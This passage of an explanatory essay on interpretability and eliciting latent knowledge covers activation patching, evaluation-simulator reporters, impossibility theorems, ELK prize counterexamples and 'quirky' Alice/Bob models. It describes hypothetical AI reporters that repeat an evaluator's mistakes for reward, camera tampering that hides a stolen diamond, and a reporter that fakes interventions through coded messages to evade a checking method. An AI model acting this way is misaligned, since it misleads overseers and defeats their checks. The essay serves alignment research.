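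Model size seems to matter, though not always in the same direction. Truth was easier to read from the activations of larger LLaMA-2 models, but the recognition features had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. All of these models are now old and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current models.

### Adjusting for the topic of a conversation

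To find which parts of a model cause a behaviour, researchers often compare prompts that produce it with prompts that don't. But the two sets may also differ in topic. If political prompts produce more toxic answers, for example, a component that responds to politics could appear to cause toxicity.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, proposed a way to adjust for confounding by topic. In their causal graph, the topic affects both the question and the toxicity of the answer, and a path runs from the question through a component of the model to the answer. They use a form of inverse-probability weighting to make topic and question independent. They then estimate how toxic the answers would be if the question stayed the same but the component responded as it would to a different question. They do this by weighting ordinary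 runs further, without patching the model.

Fotouhi and colleagues applied the method to two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, and sorted the prompts into three topics. Without the adjustment, toxicity appeared to come mainly from some of the models' layers, but with it, the contributions were spread more evenly across layers, especially in Bloomz. If this is right, disabling a few components would remove less of the toxicity than the unadjusted analysis suggests. They call the experiments preliminary and leave testing the effect of disabling components to later work.

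A model gets information about the topic only from the prompt's text, so the topic cannot affect the answer once we hold the whole prompt fixed. It can act as a confounder here only because the method replaces each question with a short numerical summary, which loses some of the text. The topics also differed little in toxicity, with rates of 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini, which limits how much confounding they could cause. Each question produces only one set of activations, so the overlap condition fails. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and compress the questions and activations to 25 dimensions each, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

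Patching avoids most of these difficulties if the two prompts have the same topic. The Chicago and Toronto prompts differ in one word, and the researcher sets the activation directly, so nothing else can influence it.

### How interventions on activations can mislead

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Ferrando and colleagues added features at about twice the size of the activations. If the added vector is at right angles to the original, the result is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long as the original. The team compared the effects with those of random features at the same strength, which helps to rule out that any large change would cause refusals. Copying an activation from a real run is a milder intervention, but it still combines one activation from the Toronto prompt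 with others from the Chicago prompt, and that combination may never occur naturally.

Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. If patching an activation raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.4 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the activation matters for every question. Averaging activations to find a direction can cause the same problem. In LLaMA-2-13B, the main difference between true and false statements pointed one way for "larger than" and the opposite way for "smaller than", so a difference in means over both sets would cancel it. This may be why adding the "smaller than" statements reduced the effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting effects for each type of question and the share of answers that changed in each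 direction.

A single direction may carry several features. If true statements in the training data are also more probable, the difference in means will mix truth with probability, and moving along it will change both. A prompt edit has the same problem when it adds an opinion but also makes the prompt longer. Training on statements together with their negations helps because the correlation between truth and probability is then reversed in half of the data. In the 13B model, this raised the effects of the difference in means from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. This kind of balancing works only for features that the researcher has thought to balance.

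Backup components, which can do another component's work when it fails, cause a different error. Suppose two components each supply a stored fact, and either is enough for a correct answer. If the researcher removes the fact from one of them, the other still supplies it and the answer stays the same, so the component appears to have no effect. But if the researcher starts from a run in which neither supplies the fact and patches it into one, the answer becomes correct. The two experiments correspond to

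Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 1 − 1 = 0
Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1

and they disagree for the same reason that the two versions of the indirect effect disagreed for written reasoning, which is that the routes are partly redundant. Running both experiments would reveal the redundancy in this case. It would not reveal a backup that stays inactive until the main component fails, because its activation in a normal run contains nothing to copy. To find that one, the researcher has to disable the main component first and then look for other components whose activity changes.

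## Telling what a model knows from what its evaluator believes

Marks and Tegmark could test their truth directions because they knew which statements were true. A developer who wants to ask a model about things people can't check has only the labels from an evaluator, a person or program that may be wrong. On most questions the model and the evaluator believe the same thing, because the same facts caused both beliefs. A model that reports its own belief can then get the same score as one that reports what it expects the evaluator to believe.

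### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with an imaginary security system. An AI operates a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine.

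If the predictor gets the video right in such a case, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere, because the picture is why the camera shows a diamond. To get at this latent knowledge, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes people can't judge.

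Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's description of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which of those places contains them. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human.

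People label the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a person did mislabel one, only the simulator would reproduce the mistake, so training would favor the simulator. Adding cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

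### The graph and an invented case

Let F be the facts, X the model's belief about them, E the evaluator's belief and Y the model's answer. The graph is

X ← F → E

with one more arrow, which depends on the model:

honest model: X → Y
evaluation simulator: E → Y

In a simulator, what the model knows (X) and its answer (Y) are associated only through the backdoor path X ← F → E → Y, where E is the evaluator's belief. So if a model's answers match what it knows, we can't conclude that they come from that knowledge. Holding E fixed would block the path. The arrow E → Y is shorthand, since the model has to predict E from what the evaluator can see.

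Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator is right about all of them. An honest model and an evaluation simulator both score 100%. We then add 50 questions that the model can also answer but the evaluator gets wrong:

| Questions | Source of the labels | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | Either | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,050 | Independent and correct | 100% | 95.2% |
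| All 1,050 | The evaluator | 95.2% | 100% |

The extra questions expose the simulator only if the correct labels come from a source other than the evaluator. If the evaluator supplies the labels, the honest model appears less accurate than the simulator.

Even with correct labels, the overall score is a poor test, because an honest model that got 50 of the first 1,000 questions wrong would score 95.2%, the same as the simulator. The researcher should report accuracy on the 50 disputed questions separately, where the honest model scores 100% and the simulator scores 0%.

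Friedl and colleagues do not describe the problem as a failure of overlap, but we can read it as one. In the first 1,000 questions, the model never believes "yes" when the evaluator believes "no", or the reverse, so there is nothing to compare once we hold the evaluator's belief fixed. If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and fit

Y = aX + bE

then X equals E on every question and the data tell us only that a + b = 1. The honest model has a = 1 and b = 0, the simulator has a = 0 and b = 1, and both fit perfectly. A million more questions of the same kind would not help.

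### Two theorems about training on feedback

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its training reward. The reward can depend directly only on things the developers can observe. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful.

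Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however its environment changes. Richens and Everitt had proved that, in a broad class of environments, such an agent must have an accurate causal model of its surroundings. Friedl and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answer to a question is true if its observations are enough to settle the question. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty, but developers can reward only the answers their evaluator judges to be true.

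The first impossibility result, Theorem 5.1, shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely judgment differs from the most likely truth. For example, if the evaluator wrongly approves a recognisable kind of faulty program 70% of the time, an agent that calls these programs correct earns the reward in 70% of cases, while an honest agent earns it in 30%. A robustly capable agent adopts the policy that earns more reward. Because it also has an accurate model of the world, it calls these programs correct while believing they are faulty.

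Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator mislabelled a random 10% of all programs, answering honestly would still earn the reward 90% of the time, and no other policy would do better. A few predictable errors are therefore a bigger concern for developers than a larger number of random ones.

Theorem 5.2 applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make some in other circumstances. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will judge true. In every training environment, the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore does perfectly in training, but repeats the evaluator's mistakes afterward. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could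 produce any of them, may produce this one.

Both theorems cover only questions about the value of a variable. They assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty of translating coordinates into places like "the vault". Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, so it doesn't directly cover a system whose answers change what people do next.

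Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. The proof rests mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training could produce any agent that performs perfectly. Since a simulator performs perfectly, training could produce one. Real training methods favor some agents over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that favors honest models for some reason other than their behavior, or one that examines their internal workings. It also doesn't apply if the developers can find correct labels for questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

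### Making the honest model simpler

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a forum post based on work with Christiano, discusses whether a preference for simplicity would favor honesty. It compares two models that share a description of the world and draw the same conclusions from it. The honest model translates the question into its internal language, then translates its conclusion back into English. The mimicking model looks up its conclusion about what a person would reply and repeats those words. It may need a shorter program than the honest model because it can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it.

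The post analyses a proposal by Christiano to remove this advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the world without its people takes 500,000 bits, describing the people takes 50,000, honest translation takes 10,000 and mimicry takes 100. The totals are

mimicking model: 500,000 + 50,000 + 100 = 550,100
honest model: 500,000 + 50,000 + 10,000 = 560,000

Christiano's idea is to give the honest model both kinds of output and consider only descriptions of people that make the two outputs agree on the training questions. How people use language is part of their description, so once the model has an honest translator, the requirement to agree fixes that part. If only one in 2^10,000 descriptions meets the requirement, specifying the right one takes 10,000 fewer bits:

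500,000 + 10,000 + 100 + (50,000 − 10,000) = 550,100

The two models now tie, which is the best result the proposal can give. The developers would still need another way to make the honest model win.

The post describes several ways to defeat the proposal. A mimicking model can use the same discount for something else, such as requiring its description of the world to predict one half of each training input from the other half, which would fix much of that description without spelling it out. Requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, makes this harder. But people can't answer every possible question, so the requirement needs an exception for questions they wouldn't understand. A model could exploit the exception by describing people who understand nothing, which the post calls the "rocks for brains" problem.

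According to the post, each of these problems is close to fatal for the version of the proposal it affects. One suggested repair is to choose the questions by a rule that doesn't refer to the model's description of people, such as asking only about basic facts. The whole analysis is theoretical, and the kind of simplicity that real training favors may not match program length.

### Interventions that the reporter defines

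In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the 2021 report, offered prizes for new approaches. Its *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas among 197 proposals and give a counterexample to each idea. The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample counts if it is conceivable, even if it is unlikely. A method that fails this test might still work on real models.

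One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. Such a change is a direct effect of the internal state on the answer. A human simulator shows no such effect, because it would give the same answer about a safe diamond and a convincing picture of one.

But a modified simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would list the situations that a person might consider possible after watching the video, and use the numbers to pick one. Its answers would depend heavily on the predictor's state, but not on whether the diamond was there. A large direct effect of the whole internal state is therefore not evidence that the answer comes from the relevant belief.

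Abram Demski proposed changing a particular belief and checking the consequences. His method uses the reporter to define the intervention:

1. Take a scene and choose a different answer to one question, for example that the diamond is gone.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. Recalculate everything downstream of the change.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible.

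With a direct translator, step 2 has to change the predictor's belief about the diamond, and step 3 then updates the alarm and the video to match. With a human simulator, the smallest change might be to erase the diamond from a few frames of the predicted video. If the predictor calculates the later frames from its unchanged belief, the diamond reappears, and the person can see that something is wrong. Unlike an ordinary evaluator, the person also knows that the diamond is gone even when the scene is too complicated to judge by eye, because they chose the change.

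The Alignment Research Center gave the proposal a prize but found two counterexamples. In one, the reporter's answers don't depend on any fixed part of the predictor. The predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in its own language, with each claim's position depending on the order in which the predictor detected things. It is then unclear what to change in step 2, and the smallest change that alters the reporter's answer may not change just one belief.

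The other counterexample is a reporter that fakes the intervention. It monitors one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who watches the video. If that part has been disturbed, the reporter treats the disturbance as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who knows this. Writing a short message takes a smaller change than altering the belief and everything connected with it, so step 2 selects the message. The reporter's answers are all plausible, so the person checking them finds nothing wrong. A researcher might notice that the reporter always monitors the same place, but the reporter could also spread its messages across the predictor.

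Both counterexamples work because Demski's method relies on the reporter to identify the variable X, which a researcher must know before intervening with do(X = x). Marks and Tegmark did not have this problem when they patched activations, because they took the replacement activations from a prompt whose truth value they already knew.

Another possible test uses the causal relations people expect between facts, such as a dog causing barking. A model that simulates its evaluator bases both "there is a dog" and "there is barking" on a prediction of what the evaluator would think, so neither fact need affect the answer about the other in the expected way. But this model and one that reports what it knows respond differently to an intervention only if it leaves the evaluator with a mistaken belief. If developers had such cases, with correct answers, they could add them to the training data instead.

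They could instead look for independences that the answers should satisfy. If A → B → C, then A and C are independent among cases with the same B. An evaluator who can see only the sum A + C must infer both from it, so the evaluator's beliefs about A and C may remain associated, and the simulator would reproduce that association. But human categories are rough summaries of a more detailed world, so the true values may also violate the expected independence, and a strict test could then reject an honest model.

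### Creating the missing disagreements

Researchers can study the problem by training models to give wrong answers to questions whose right answers are known. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

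They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' activations. In the main test, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates the situation of developers who can check answers to easy questions but need to know which answers to hard ones are correct. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so the probe could learn to read either one, and testing it on Bob's prompts shows which it learned.

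Mallen and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method scored 0.79. It was logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to each question. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.53 at identifying the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best method recovered was

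(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% from the unrounded figures. The best method recovered 89% when the probe didn't also have to cope with harder questions. The share recovered on hard questions also tended to rise with the capability of the original model. This is good evidence that the models still represented the correct answers while giving Bob's.

The results depended on several choices:

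- **Layer:** Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's easy questions. A researcher can apply this rule without labels for the hard questions.
- **Training data:** Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when it learned from all the data, although the ability to use unlabelled data was supposed to be its main advantage.
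- **Wording:** When the questions for Mistral 7B came in many different formats, the share that contrast-consistent search recovered fell from 67% to about zero. Logistic regression on both answers fell only from 87% to 83%.
- **Subject:** On a set of science questions, the best method overall recovered only 40%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the correct ones. They combined the probe outputs from every layer, recorded the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far a new example departed from it. The best versions of the detector scored 0.95 on average at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

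The detector may succeed partly by recognising the context rather than by detecting falsehood, since the two sets also differ in the name in the prompt. On questions about who wrote which book, one of the best versions scored 0.88 even though the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes. A useful control would add a third name that is absent from the detector's training data and whose questions the model answers correctly.

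Quirky models are also easier to study than the system in the vault. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules and appear only when a keyword is present, and the same fine-tuning taught the model to give correct answers for Alice. A model trained only on an evaluator's judgments might have no context in which it reports the truth. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and all eight are now old. Most importantly, the researchers could measure success only because they knew the answers to the hard questions.

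### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues instead vary the evaluator during training and describe it in every prompt. When they use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator that makes no mistakes. They hope the model will have learned how answers depend on the evaluator, and so will give this one its best answers.

In the main test of accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt stated its level. The model was then tested with a label of zero, a value absent from training. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after training without labels and 48.4% after training with shuffled labels. The model learned to use the label in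 six of the nine runs, but continued to agree with wrong answers in the other three.

The test is easier than the problem it is meant to represent. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it, so part of the training rewarded the truth over agreement with the user. The model only had to extend a pattern it had seen, and never had to answer correctly where every evaluator in training was wrong.

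The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to similar proposals in 2022. A model trained on a series of increasingly careful evaluators may learn to simulate each of them, including their mistakes. If the developers describe an evaluator better than any in the training data, the model has no example of how that evaluator would judge. It may simulate one who is only slightly more careful than the most careful one in training and still misses some kinds of tampering. To test for this, researchers could have every evaluator in training make the same mistake, then check whether the model still makes it when the prompt describes a perfect evaluator.
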